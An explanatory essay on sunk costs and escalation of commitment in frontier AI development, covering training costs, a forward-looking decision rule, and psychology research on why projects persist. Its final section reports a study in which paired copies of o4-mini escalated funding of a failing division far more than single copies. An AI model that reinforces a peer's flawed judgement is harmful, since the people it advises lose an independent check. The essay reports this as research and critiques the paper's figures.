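# Sunk costs and unadmitted delays in frontier AI development

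## What counts as a delay and when continuing is a mistake

Companies often finish frontier AI models, which are among the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day, later than planned. Anthropic, an American AI company, planned to release Claude Opus 3.5 in 2024. That November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said only that the model would come "at some point", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic delays next-gen AI model Opus 3.5 with no new timeline*.

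While a model is late, its developer keeps paying for computers and staff and must repeatedly decide whether to continue. A sunk cost is money, time or effort already spent that no later decision can recover, but it tends to influence the decision anyway. Researchers who study organisations use the term "escalation of commitment" for putting more into a failing course of action when the expected future return no longer justifies it. But many late projects deserve to continue, and telling them from the failing ones takes some knowledge of how developers build models, what the remaining work costs and what else the same computers could do.

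### How developers build a frontier model, and what it costs

A model project is the work on one named model, from planning to release or cancellation. It is part of a programme, which is the company's whole effort to build frontier models, including its staff, chips and data centres. A programme outlasts any one model and costs at least ten times as much as a model project. Much confusion about "the cost of a model" comes from mixing the two figures.

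Before a model's final training run, researchers run experiments at various scales, generate synthetic training data and test which ideas deserve a full-size run. They also train some models that the company never releases. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated how much of the money goes into this exploration. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing power for research and development in 2024, and only about $500 million of that paid for the final runs behind released models such as GPT-4.5. At two smaller Chinese developers, the final runs took 22.6% of $141 million (MiniMax) and 12.3% of $216 million (Z.ai). The sample is small, the error margins are wide, and the figures count dollars rather than calculations performed, but at all three companies most of the spending went to work other than the final runs.

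Pretraining comes next. It is the first and usually largest training run, in which the model learns from a very broad body of data. Amodei described it as taking months and tens of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then shapes the model's skills and behaviour. People score its answers, and reinforcement learning, which trains by reward, makes the kinds of answer that score better more likely.

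Epoch AI, the research organisation for which Denain and Wu wrote, estimates that training Grok 4 cost $490 million. Elon Musk's company xAI released the model in July 2025. The estimate corresponds to 246 million hours on an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, and is based on known details of the preceding model and assumptions about how far xAI scaled up. The split between pretraining and reinforcement learning is less certain. According to TBPN Digest's *Grok 4 launches at the AI frontier posting record benchmark scores* (2025), xAI used as much computing for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, for the first time in the industry. That would mean roughly $245 million for each, but the digest is a secondary source and does not explain how it reached its claim.

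By the same figures, a run of that size would occupy 100,000 H100 chips for a little over 100 days, at about $2 per chip-hour. At that rate, a week of repeated work on such a cluster costs about $33 million before salaries. For an earlier generation of models, Epoch AI's *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* put research staff at 29–49% of development cost, hardware at 47–67% and energy at 2–6%.

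Testing follows training and includes internal checks and outside audits, often with AI safety groups in the United States and Britain. None of the estimates above lists the cost of testing separately. To release the model, the company needs enough chips to run it for customers.

Dates can slip at any of these stages. An idea that worked in a small experiment may fail in a large run. Software faults and slow code can hold up pretraining, and Amodei said most of the difficulty there was in engineering details rather than scientific breakthroughs. He also said that a model's "intelligence" and "personality" can change unpredictably from one version to the next, and that getting them right is more an art than a science, which makes post-training hard to schedule. If a model then does badly in testing, developers return it to post-training and the testers have to start over, and nobody can say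 in advance how many times this will happen.

A company's whole AI programme costs far more than a single training run. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training in 2025, out of total expenses of about $9.7 billion, according to figures that Epoch AI took from press reports. A year later the company filed an S-1, the document that an American company publishes before it sells shares to the public. Using that filing, Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* puts the company's computing bill for the first half of 2026 at $8.95 billion, and estimates that at least $5.93 billion of this went on training, research and internal use. In the third quarter Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. A training run like Grok 4's would cost about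 5% of that quarterly bill. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* reports that OpenAI had committed to about $50 billion of computing for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

Commitments for later years are even larger. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) takes that figure from the S-1, while Tom's Hardware added up the chip contracts and got roughly $800 billion. Any single model project accounts for only a small fraction of either total.

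### Kinds of delay

A performance delay is a postponement because the model is not good enough or not finished. A safety delay is one that the developer attributes to security, misuse or the model's own behaviour. This definition relies on the developer's explanation because outsiders usually have nothing else to go by, but a safety reason can sound better than admitting that the model disappointed. In principle, a developer could also describe a safety delay as a performance delay, since a model that behaves badly in tests is in one sense unfinished.

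A government can also impose a delay by forbidding a release or by making it wait for a licence, an inspection or a court ruling. The developer may still decide whether to continue the project in the meantime, but it does not set the release date.

Other delays come from shortages of chips or electric power. Developers buy capacity long before they use it, so underestimating their needs one year causes a shortage the next. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic's filing mentions purchases 12 to 18 months ahead. A typical one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion up front, according to an estimate in Epoch AI's collection, and no company can build one at short notice to keep to its schedule. Supply is growing quickly, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) cites an estimate of three- to fourfold growth in the amount of text that the world's AI chips could generate. But Anthropic told investors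 that its customers had consistently wanted more computing than it had.

It can be hard to tell why a model was delayed, as with Opus 3.5. The Decoder mentioned the delay alongside reports of disappointing new models at OpenAI and Google, which suggests that performance was the reason, but it did not quote Amodei giving a reason.

### Sunk costs and escalation

Virtually every investment by a firm involves sunk costs, as the finance researcher Guenzel notes. In a model project, these include the electricity used in a training run and the salaries of the staff who oversaw it. The cost of chips the company owns is largely not sunk, because the company can use them for other work or sell them. If it cancels a model, the data, code and lessons may still be useful for the next one. An outsider who reads that a cancelled model "cost" $500 million therefore doesn't know how much the company lost.

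Arkes and Blumer, two psychologists whose experiments made the subject famous, stated the textbook rule that "sunk costs are irrelevant to current decisions". They were answering a nuclear industry executive who had argued the opposite. He wanted to get new plants under construction before opponents noticed, because nobody in their right mind would stop a project with a million tons of steel and concrete already in the ground. The psychologists conceded that he may have been right about how people behave. But the concrete already poured is a reason to finish a power station only if it makes the station cheaper to finish.

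According to Brockner (1992), escalation can occur only when a manager faces a series of decisions, has received bad news about the money spent so far, is uncertain whether more money will reach the goal, and has a real choice about whether to continue. A manager in that situation may well be right to persist. Persisting counts as escalation here only if the future return no longer justifies the future spending.

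A company can wrongly continue a single model project, a whole programme, or both. It might promptly cancel a disappointing model and move its chips to a successor, while the programme as a whole keeps spending tens of billions of dollars that it will never earn back. Another company might waste half a year on a doomed model within a worthwhile programme. Evidence about the smaller decision transfers poorly to the larger one because the remaining costs, the alternatives and usually the decision-makers are different.

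### The forward-looking test

A sound decision to continue compares only things that still lie ahead. Let p be the chance that the project succeeds, V the value of success, C the remaining cost, and A the net value of the best other use of the same computers and staff. The developer should continue if

pV − C > A

The rule does not include the money already spent. It does depend on the term A, which is easy to forget. In *Nozick on Sunk Costs*, Steele (1996) defends the economists' doctrine against the philosopher Robert Nozick and points out that economists stated it for many years without the words "sunk costs". They treated it as one conclusion of the theory of opportunity costs, which holds that the true cost of using a resource is the best thing one could otherwise have done with it.

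In a hypothetical case, a developer has spent $500 million on a model that is now late. Finishing it will cost another $300 million, and there is a 0.4 chance of success, which would be worth $1 billion. The expected benefit is 0.4 × $1 billion, or $400 million. Continuing is therefore worth $100 million, which is the expected benefit minus the $300 million still to be spent.

In total, the project will cost $800 million for an expected benefit of $400 million, an expected loss of $400 million. If the developer had known these figures at the start, it should not have begun. But stopping now loses the full $500 million already spent, while continuing loses $400 million on average. The developer can therefore be right to finish the project even if a critic is right that it will never earn back its cost.

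Now suppose the same chips and researchers could produce a net $150 million on another project. Continuing the late project is then a mistake that costs the company $50 million in expectation, even though its expected return is still positive. If test results lower the chance of success to 0.25, the expected benefit falls to $250 million, which is less than the cost of getting it. The developer should then stop even if its computers would otherwise stand idle.

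For AI companies, A can be large. According to figures in Tom's Hardware, Anthropic took in $16.29 billion of revenue in the first half of 2026 and spent $2.38 billion on serving paying customers, or about $6.80 of revenue per dollar of serving. That is an average, and the next dollar spent on capacity might earn much less. Still, if a company is turning customers away because it lacks chips, training a doubtful model for another month means giving up revenue from those customers, even if the accounts show no extra payment.

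Under a take-or-pay contract, a company pays for computing power whether or not it uses it, so the contract price doesn't affect the comparison between continuing a project and stopping it. The money the chips could earn in another use still counts. A finance department that charges the project for both the full contract price and those lost earnings has counted the same chips twice.

Each kind of delay affects a different part of the formula. A disappointing test score mostly lowers p. A safety problem adds the repair cost to C, and may lower V if the developer can release only a restricted version. A wait for government approval postpones the benefit, and customers may have gone elsewhere by then. A chip shortage raises A, because other teams in the company want the same machines.

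### Sound reasons to persist

Past spending cannot justify future spending, but it often changes p, C, V or A. When it does, a well-run company will behave as though past spending mattered in itself.

The plainest case is a project near its end. Northcraft (1986) observes that in projects with large early costs, a small amount of spending at the end often brings large returns, even when those returns do not recover the earlier costs. In the invented example, if the developer spends $200 million of the remaining $300 million and nothing else changes, the value of continuing rises from $100 million to $300 million. Late in a project, a setback may therefore not justify stopping, even if it would have in the first month. In *Dollars, Sense, and Sunk Costs*, Northcraft and Wolf (1984) built a life-cycle model on this effect, using an accounting measure of the rate of return on future costs to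 work out when bad news about a project should matter.

This also makes the evidence hard to interpret. Money spent and nearness to completion usually rise together, and Boehne (2002) reports that several well-known experiments on sunk costs had never separated them. Biologists had met the same problem earlier. Robert Trivers had proposed that parents favour offspring in which they have invested more; Richard Dawkins and Tamsin Carlisle replied that older offspring need less further investment. The essay *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* recounts an experiment with mice that separated the two explanations. Some mothers had raised eight pups and others four, and researchers removed four pups from some of the larger litters shortly before a male intruder arrived. Mothers with eight pups present fought harder than mothers with four, but those with four fought equally hard whether they had reared four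 or eight, so past effort made no difference. Nobody can run such an experiment on a company, which is one reason arguments about particular projects go on so long.

Failure can also provide information about the work ahead. In *Do Sunk Costs Matter?*, McAfee, Mialon and Mialon (2010) argue that in a broad range of situations it is rational to let sunk costs affect a decision because of the information they carry, reputation, or limits on money and time. *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* reproduces a passage from a 2007 version that relies on the hazard rate, the chance that the next unit of spending completes the project, given that everything spent so far has not. If F(s) is the probability that the project finishes by the time total spending reaches s, and f(s) is the corresponding density, the hazard rate is f(s) / (1 − F(s)). Unless this rate is exactly constant, the amount already spent gives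 a company information about whether to continue.

A rising hazard favours persistence, as when a team has a known list of faults and each repair brings it closer to finishing. A falling hazard counts against persistence. The research stage of a model project can easily have a falling hazard, since each failed run is evidence that the approach itself may be wrong. Suppose a new training method is either sound, in which case each run has an even chance of success, or useless, and the developer initially thinks these are equally likely. A run costs $100 million, success is worth $1 billion, and the chips have no better use.

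| Failed runs so far | Chance that the method is sound | Chance that the next run succeeds | Expected benefit of the next run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25% | $250m |
| 1 | 33% | 17% | $167m |
| 2 | 20% | 10% | $100m |
| 3 | 11% | 6% | $56m |

After one failure, the developer should try again. After two, it can expect only to break even on a third attempt, and after three it should give up. The same rule leads it to continue after losing $100 million and to cancel after losing $300 million. An observer who saw only the spending might wrongly conclude that the developer had only then started acting sensibly.

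The simple formula treats C as a single payment, but most projects can stop partway. That gives the developer an option, meaning the right to decide later with better information, and the option has value. By the simple formula, continuing the late model with a 0.25 chance of success had an expected loss of $50 million. Now suppose the first $50 million of the remaining cost buys a test that reveals for certain whether the model will succeed. The developer pays the other $250 million only if the test shows success, which happens one time in four and brings in $1 billion. The whole plan is then worth 0.25 × $750 million − $50 million, or $137.5 million.

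McAfee and colleagues also argue that bad news can sometimes strengthen the case for continuing, because a large loss suggests that outcomes vary widely, which tends to make options worth more. The logic is sound but dangerous in practice, because all of the option's value comes from the cases in which the company stops. A company that has never cancelled anything should therefore not put much weight on its options. If the developer in the example pays for the test and then finishes the model regardless of the result, it is back to losing $50 million on average.

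Limits of time and money affect the decision mostly through A. McAfee and colleagues argue that someone with few years left has less time to recover the cost of starting something new, and so has less reason to abandon what is already under way. A developer that has spent most of its funds may likewise be unable to afford a fresh start, which would make the late model its best remaining option. Switching also has drawbacks. *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* describes a hypothetical program that never commits the sunk-cost error but also never finishes anything, because it is always too optimistic about new projects and always picks the most promising one.

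Reputation is the hardest of these reasons to judge, because it matters whose reputation is at stake. A company known for dropping projects may struggle to find partners, which is a real future cost of stopping. A manager's concern for their own reputation, however, can work against the company. Kanodia, Bushman and Dickhaut (1989), in *Escalation Errors and the Sunk Cost Effect*, consider a department manager who buys production equipment, soon learns of a cheaper way to do the same work, and refuses to switch. They explain the refusal by reputation and by information that the manager has and others lack. On this account, refusing is rational for the manager because switching would reveal the earlier mistake, but it leaves the company with higher production costs. *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* similarly argues that Britain and France kept financing the supersonic airliner Concorde, which the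 British government privately regarded as a commercial disaster, because coalitions of politicians and officials kept finding it in their own interest to continue. A decision can therefore be rational for everyone who took part in it and still be escalation for the organisation that paid, so a company's decision has to be judged using the company's own V and C.

### What an outsider would need to know

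Knowing that a project failed can make the decision to continue it look worse than it was. Barry Staw (1981), who did much to found this field, asked whether the famous examples reveal a syndrome of bad decisions or whether observers merely attach that label to decisions that happened to turn out badly. In the invented example, it was right to continue even though a project with a 0.4 chance of success fails more often than not.

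Michael Bowen, a management researcher, argued that much of the literature on escalation had never studied projects that were known to be failing. He held that calling a project "failing" is only an opinion unless its results can be judged against a credible standard that existed beforehand. *Dilemmas Within Decisions to Recommit Resources to a Course of Action* (Bowen, 1987) reported a study of 208 students who made investment decisions. They invested more when the feedback was ambiguous and stopped when it was clearly bad. After poor results, they reinvested less if they had a set of criteria to judge by. A later laboratory test, *The Effects of Feedback Equivocality On Escalation of Commitment*, found the same pattern in decisions about marketing a software product. Students investing an experimenter's money are in a very different position from a board funding a data centre, but the results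 fit the idea that some apparent escalation is honest uncertainty.

The projected cost of Expo 86, a world's fair in Vancouver, rose from $78 million to $1.5 billion, and its estimated operating loss passed $300 million. Staw and his colleague Jerry Ross presented it as a model case of escalation. For *The Dynamics of the Escalation Phenomenon*, Radzicki, Bowen and colleagues interviewed William Bennett, the provincial premier who had proposed the fair. He said it was meant to draw international attention to the province, promote tourism, encourage trade around the Pacific and develop the site for later use. If so, the critics had judged the fair against a profit it was never meant to make. The researchers also built a computer model in which a project manager keeps updating estimates of cost and benefit. It produced the kind of spending that people call escalation without any error of judgement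 by the manager. This shows that Bennett could have avoided such an error, but does little to show that he did. A politician's account of his aims, given to researchers after the criticism, is weak evidence of what they were when he made the decisions. A written statement of the aims from the start would have been far better evidence.

An outsider who wants to call a company's persistence escalation would therefore need most of the following:

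- The standard of success that the company set before the bad news arrived, and whether it later changed that standard to suit the results.
- What the people in charge knew and believed on the day of the decision, including their estimate of p. Later events do not count.
- The remaining cost. Press reports nearly always give the total, which is the wrong number.
- Some idea of what else the company could have done with the same chips and people, and of how much of the work a successor could reuse.
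- Evidence that there was a choice. A developer that is waiting for a regulator, or bound by a contract that costs as much to break as to fulfil, has less of one than it seems.
- The reasons that the participants gave each other at the time. A memorandum arguing that the company has spent too much to stop is about as direct as evidence gets, although a bad argument can accompany a sound decision.

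Companies seldom publish any of this about a model that is still in progress. The public can see when a model is late, but lateness is not a substitute for that information. A missed date shows that the original schedule was wrong. It may lower p if the cause is a method that does not work, but it may just as well mean that the engineers found and repaired a fault, in which case the model is now more likely to succeed than when the company announced the date. Two developers that are both six months late and have spent the same amount may therefore differ in whether they should stop.

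By November 2024 the public knew the year Anthropic had intended to release Opus 3.5 and knew that Amodei would no longer name a date. Amodei had also said that the smaller Haiku 3.5 already matched the older Opus 3 while running faster and more cheaply. This bears on V, because a new Opus would have to be considerably better than the old one to be worth its price. Nobody outside Anthropic knew the remaining cost, the chance of success or what else the chips could be used for. An observer could therefore call the model late but could not say whether continuing was a mistake.

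## Why people keep funding projects they started

Nobody outside Anthropic could know whether the company would have kept working on Opus 3.5 if it had not already spent so much on it. Researchers can make that kind of comparison in an experiment. They give two groups the same information about a project's future, but one group has already chosen the project or paid for it. If that group is more willing to continue, the project's prospects cannot explain the difference. Psychologists have tested several mechanisms in roughly this way since the 1970s, and the evidence for some is stronger than for others.

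### Responsibility for the first decision

Barry Staw explained continued funding as self-justification. Someone whose choice turns out badly can admit the mistake or try to show that the choice was right, for example by investing more. *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (Staw, 1976) tested this idea on 240 business students, who played a financial executive at a company with falling profits. The executive must give $10 million for research and development to a single division, either consumer products or industrial products. Five years later in the story, the student sees how both divisions have done and divides another $20 million between them.

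Some students made the first choice themselves, while others learned that a different executive had made it. The chosen division then either recovered or kept declining. Students who had made the choice and seen it fail gave the failing division about $13 million of the $20 million. The other three groups each gave the division chosen earlier an average of $8 million to $10 million. Students therefore gave extra money after bad results mainly when they had made the original choice themselves.

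The task has no correct answer, since a declining division may need research more than a healthy one. But the students who had made the earlier funding decision saw the same figures as those who had not, so having made it should not have affected their answers.

Later attempts to repeat the result have been less successful. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers, in Economics and Business Review (2021), gave Staw's text in Polish to 425 people and excluded those who rushed or took unusually long, which left 365. That was about 50% more than in the original study, and enough for an 80% chance of detecting a fairly small effect (0.26 standard deviations). Participants gave more money to divisions that had done well. Responsibility for the first decision had no measurable effect, and the combination of responsibility and failure had no additional effect (p = 0.70).

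Staw's students wrote a short justification of their first choice and put their names on every page of the case materials. When Białek and colleagues repeated the study, they left out the written justification because Staw's hypothesis did not mention it, and because writing about a decision might simply help people remember the details. But if self-justification drives the effect, leaving it out may have mattered a good deal.

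*Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in FORRT's online atlas of replications, lists this failure beside a mixed result from Schultze and Schulz-Hardt (2022). A newer preregistered test, *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), found partial support for Staw. Responsibility probably matters in some conditions, but nobody has established which. If having to justify a decision publicly is one of them, an executive who has promised a model to investors is closer to Staw's students than to the anonymous Polish participants.

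### Money already spent and the dislike of waste

In *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, Arkes and Blumer (1985) tested whether having already spent money on a project makes people more willing to continue it. In their best-known scenario, the reader is president of an airline company that has put $10 million into developing a plane invisible to radar. When the project is 90% complete, a competitor starts selling a radar-invisible plane that is faster and far more economical. Of 48 students, 41 said the company should spend the last 10% of the money to finish its plane. Another 60 students read that the company had spent nothing so far and that an employee had suggested spending the last $1 million of the research budget on such a plane. Only 10 agreed.

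The two versions, in which 85% and 17% said yes, differed in more than past spending. In the first, $1 million completes a $10 million plane, while in the second it pays for the whole plane, which might therefore be a poor one. Arkes and Blumer addressed this by running the second version again with a budget of $10 million, and again 10 of 60 students said yes. That made the planes comparable, but it also raised the remaining cost tenfold. The forward-looking test requires a control group that could buy the same plane for the same remaining $1 million, and neither control group could.

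Other students estimated how likely the plane was to succeed financially. Those who read about the past spending gave an average of 41%, and those who read about the new proposal gave 34%. Past investment may therefore raise people's estimate of p, the chance of success, as well as their willingness to ignore it. The experiment could not show whether optimism led people to continue or they became optimistic to justify continuing.

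The same researchers ran a test with real purchases. They randomly charged the first 60 people who came to buy season tickets at a university theatre either the full $15 or a discounted price of $13 or $8. After removing six people who had come as couples, they counted how many tickets each person used. In the first half of the season, those who had paid full price used 4.11 tickets on average, compared with 3.32 for those with the small discount and 3.29 for those with the large one. This is a much cleaner design than the one with the plane, because a random discount isn't evidence of how good the plays are.

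The experiment is also weaker evidence than its fame suggests. Each group had fewer than 20 people, and the differences were statistically significant only in a one-tailed test, which counts a difference only if it is in the predicted direction. People who had paid $13 went no more often than people who had paid $8. The groups did not differ significantly in the second half of the season.

Arkes and Blumer proposed that people keep funding projects because they dislike wasting things or appearing wasteful, and stopping amounts to admitting that the money already spent was wasted. In one of their scenarios, a printing company can pay $10,000 for a bankrupt competitor's press that runs 50% faster than its present one, at about half the cost. When the company had just spent $200,000 on delivery trucks, 49 of 64 students would buy the press, compared with only 43 of 81 when it had just spent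 the $200,000 on a press of its own, although the bargain offered the same proportional improvement. Some who refused said that they already had a good, expensive new press.

That result is relevant to AI development, where a cheaper training method may appear soon after a company has paid for a run using the old one. Dislike of waste can keep a late project going and can also stop people from buying its replacement.

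*Revisiting the Psychology of Waste* repeated three later studies by Arkes on this theme. Reviewers judged the plan before the researchers knew the results, which makes it harder to publish only the successes. Two of the three replicated, and in one of those, participants rated avoiding waste as their most important reason.

Another of the 1985 scenarios is less convincing. Students imagined they had bought two ski-trip tickets for the same weekend, one for $100 and one for $50, and expected to enjoy the $50 trip more. Of 61 students, 33 chose the $100 trip. But in a later version, students imagined they had won both tickets in a radio contest, and 44 of 86 still chose the one worth $100. Arkes and Blumer took this as a reason to doubt whether it matters that the money is one's own. It may equally mean that many people assume a more expensive trip is better, in which case the original result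 had little to do with sunk costs.

They also gave the ski question to 61 economics students who had learned about sunk costs that semester, and to two groups of psychology students. About a third of each group chose the $100 trip, so having studied sunk costs made no difference. That share was well below the 54% who chose it in the first experiment, which asked the same kind of student the same question.

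### How losses look from inside a failing project

Prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people judge gains and losses, can explain why people keep funding a project even without a feeling of waste. People judge outcomes against a reference point, and each further dollar of loss hurts less than the one before. Someone who has already lost a lot therefore has little to fear from losing more and a lot to gain from a recovery. Arkes and Blumer cite a finding that bets on long shots at racetracks are most popular in the last race of the day, when many bettors are behind.

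The hypothetical developer from the previous section shows how this leads to a mistake. It has spent $500 million, finishing will cost another $300 million, and its chance of earning $1 billion has fallen to 0.25. Continuing would lose $50 million on average. Suppose a manager values a gain of x million dollars at √x and a loss at −√x, a simple curve with the right shape.

| Choice | Value if the manager counts from before the project | Value if the manager counts from today |
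|---|---|---|
| Stop | −√500 = −22.4 | 0 |
| Continue | 0.25 × √200 − 0.75 × √800 = −17.7 | 0.25 × √700 − 0.75 × √300 = −6.4 |

A manager who still feels the $500 million as a loss prefers to continue, but would prefer to stop after accepting that the money is gone, even with the same tastes. If losses also weigh more heavily than gains, as prospect theory holds, neither column's ranking changes.

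People also give extra weight to outcomes that are certain. Cancelling a model makes the loss certain immediately, while continuing leaves some chance, however small, of avoiding it. This account fits the plane scenario well, but it also fits the evidence for the other explanations. Arkes and Blumer thought it described the pattern without explaining why sure losses are so unpleasant, so they used people's aversion to waste to explain that.

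### Closeness to completion

In the airline scenario, the president had spent 90% of the money and the plane was 90% complete, so either fact could explain a decision to continue. Conlon and Garland (1993), in *The Role of Project Completion Information in Resource Allocation Decisions*, told participants how much a company had spent and how near the project was to completion, varying the two independently. Completion strongly affected willingness to continue, while the amount spent had little effect. Boehne and Paese (2000) ran what they called a strong test and again found that completion mattered.

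Much of what people call the sunk-cost effect may therefore be a completion effect. This is partly sensible, because a nearly finished project usually costs less to finish. But Conlon and Garland suspected that finishing also gradually becomes a goal of its own and replaces the original goal of profit. The two motives lead to opposite decisions when the product has lost its value. If nobody will buy the radar-proof plane, someone seeking profit should stop even at 90% complete, while someone set on finishing would still build the rest.

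It is also easy to misjudge how close a model is to completion. During pretraining, engineers know what share of the planned data the model has processed, and a run that is 90% through has about 10% of its computing left. But the model still needs post-training and testing after that, so a team that judges its progress by the pretraining run will feel much closer to release than it is.

### How reliable the effects are

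Experiments have found sunk-cost effects inconsistently. Białek and colleagues cite studies that found escalation in simulated management decisions (1994) but not in a marketing setting (1993), and among German but not Chinese participants (2017). Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell (2021) replicated sunk-cost findings. Negrini, Riedl and Wibral (2020) gave the same people the traditional imaginary scenarios and a task in which they actually had to act. The scenarios produced a sunk-cost effect, but in the task, past investment made people less willing to continue.

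Susceptibility to sunk costs does not seem to be a fixed trait. *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* describes a 1993 study in which children answered two sunk-cost questions. About half gave the sunk-cost answer, but a child's answer to one question hardly predicted the answer to the other (a correlation of 0.17). Białek and colleagues found that skill with numbers and a habit of reflection did not predict escalation, but their sample showed no escalation, so the study could hardly have detected a link. Hiring smarter managers therefore probably would not solve the problem.

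Pooling many studies helps a little. Roth, Robbert and Straus (2015), in *On the Sunk-Cost Effect in Economic Decision-Making*, distinguished decisions about using something already paid for, such as a theatre ticket, from decisions about putting more into an unfinished project. Only the second kind resembles the choice facing an AI developer, so the cleanest classic experiment tests the less relevant kind. Sleesman and colleagues (2012) pooled research on the causes of escalation. *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* concludes from their work that escalation is a collection of behaviours, including protecting one's image, managers acting against the owners' interests, and a lack of information or alternatives. A single average effect would describe none of these very well, and it would be too high if journals have tended to publish studies that found an effect.

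Past investments can influence people who did not make them. Białek and colleagues mention an experiment in which people were more likely to go on eating a bland cake because someone else had put time, effort and money into it. In the plane scenario, 37 of 58 students recommended finishing the project when the story was about a company they did not run, fewer than among students who imagined being the company's president. This complicates the advice to hand a troubled project to a new manager, which Barton, Duchon and Dunegan examined in *An empirical test of Staw and Ross's prescriptions* (1989).

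### Basketball players and cancer drugs

Students making decisions for an imaginary company have nothing to lose, so *Sunk Costs in the NBA* (Staw and Hoang, 1995) looked at professional basketball, where teams take turns choosing new players in an annual draft. A team that uses an early choice on one player gives up all the others it could have taken. Staw and Hoang found that teams gave players chosen early more time on court and kept them longer than their performance warranted, even after allowing for injuries, trades and playing position.

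However, a team drafts a player early because its scouts think he will be good, and they may know things that his statistics do not yet show. Camerer and Weber (1999) controlled better for such explanations and still found an effect, though a smaller one. Leeds, Leeds and Motomura (2015) compared players drafted just before and just after a cut-off, such as the end of the first round, who should have been almost equally promising. They found no sign that teams favoured the more expensive players. Together, the three studies provide only weak evidence of a large effect in basketball, and whether there is a small one remains unclear.

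Guedj and Scharfstein (2004), in *Organizational Scope and Investment*, followed 235 cancer drugs that entered human trials between 1990 and 2002. Phase I trials mainly check safety, Phase II trials test for signs that the drug works, and Phase III trials test it in many more patients. Small firms that had never brought a drug to market were more likely than established firms to move a drug from Phase I to Phase II. But their Phase II results were much less promising, and their drugs were less likely to reach Phase III or win approval.

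The pattern was stronger among small firms with plenty of cash. Guedj and Scharfstein concluded that their managers are reluctant to abandon their only viable drug, even when doing so would benefit shareholders. A manager at a large company can drop a weak candidate and move to another, but at a firm with one drug, stopping may end the manager's job and the firm itself. A large cash balance also lets the firm start the next trial without an outside investor's approval.

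Part of this behaviour may be sound. A firm with no other drug has fewer uses for its scientists, so A is low and the forward-looking test is easier to pass. But the firm could return the cash to shareholders, who have other uses for it. The pattern was also stronger in well-funded firms, which is hard to explain by a lack of alternatives alone and points towards managers' interests.

An AI company whose survival depends on one line of models is in a similar position. If the line fails, its leaders lose far more than their investors, who can own shares in several competitors. Google, by contrast, could close a model line and still earn money from advertising. But an AI company that cancels one disappointing model can move its chips and researchers to the next model, while a firm whose only molecule has failed often cannot reuse its resources this way. The comparison therefore applies more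 to a company's willingness to question its whole programme than to its willingness to cancel one model. If the comparison holds, the problem should get worse when money is easy to raise.

### Reasonable bets judged in hindsight

Bowen objected that researchers call a decision "escalation" because it turned out badly. *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* adds that persistence can be useful even when a particular project disappoints, because people who drop everything at the first setback never learn what their projects were worth. It cites the economist Felix Hoeffler, who argued in 2008 that humans accept some losses in return for faster learning, and supports this with experiments in which the sunk-cost effect shrank or vanished once participants could learn from repeated results. The essay finds convincing examples of sunk-cost bias mostly in large organisations.

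Hindsight cannot explain the experimental results. Staw compared students who had made the first choice with students who had the same figures but had not made it, rather than singling out those whose divisions had failed. The theatre buyers got their discounts at random, and nobody judged them by whether they enjoyed the plays. In the drug study, Guedj and Scharfstein did use later results, but they compared hundreds of decisions across two kinds of firm, so bad luck with any one drug could not have produced the pattern.

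The argument about learning is harder to answer. Students who read that a plane is 90% complete may reasonably infer that its engineers are competent, and nothing in the scenario rules this out. In the studies that excluded such inferences most carefully, such as those using random ticket prices or basketball cut-offs, the sunk-cost effect was small or absent. The experiments therefore show that people sometimes persist for bad reasons, but they are little evidence that most late projects continue for those reasons.

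Companies can also stop too early, and that mistake stays hidden because nobody sees what the cancelled product would have become. Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester ran two experiments with innovation managers and found that persisting with a failing project and abandoning a promising one had different effects on how far managers escalated their commitment to their next project. How a manager handles a delayed AI model may therefore depend on which mistake they made last time.

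### Escalation in language models

Companies increasingly use language models to help make decisions, so it matters whether the models have learned this habit from human writing. *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025) reports 6,500 trials of Staw's task and variations on it, all run on one model, an April 2025 version of OpenAI's o4-mini.

When deciding alone, o4-mini did the opposite of Staw's students and invested slightly less in a failing division if it had made the first choice itself. It gave the division an average of $4.65 million of the $20 million, compared with $5.18 million when a predecessor had made the choice. As an adviser to a human executive, the model supported none of 500 proposals to put more money into a failing division.

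The results changed when two copies of the model discussed the decision over three rounds of messages. Escalation occurred in 46.2% of 249 trials when one copy decided and the other only advised, and in 99.2% of 251 trials when the two decided jointly as equals. If that is right, a second opinion from a similar model can make escalation more likely, and a company that has several models review its research spending may find that they agree with each other instead of catching mistakes.

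These figures need confirmation, though. The paper gives the average share of money for one division as 0.462 in the first group and 0.992 in the second, the same values as the escalation rates, but 0.487 for both groups together. The groups are almost equal in size, so the combined average should be about 0.73, and at least one of the numbers is wrong. In one passage of their discussion, Barkett and colleagues also count this experiment among those in which the model behaved rationally. They did not test a single copy deliberating for three rounds, so longer deliberation may account for some of the difference from the solo trials.

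In a final experiment, o4-mini played a finance executive who had championed a declining division for more than 20 years. The executive was going through a divorce, had a child's university fees to pay and held stock options tied to the division. Across 2,000 trials, o4-mini gave the division an average of 69% of a $50 million budget. But such an executive has a financial reason to favour the division, even with no attachment to past spending. The experiment also had no comparison group without these pressures, only an assumed neutral share of 50%.

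The 2,000 trials contain less information than answers from 2,000 people would, because repeating a prompt to one model is closer to asking one person many times. The median and quartiles in the paper imply that at least a quarter of the answers were exactly 64.61% and at least another quarter were exactly 83.60%. Barkett and colleagues warn that other and later models may behave differently, so a developer that wants a model's advice on whether to continue a late project would have to repeat the test with the models and instructions it uses.

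## How delays are hidden inside an organisation

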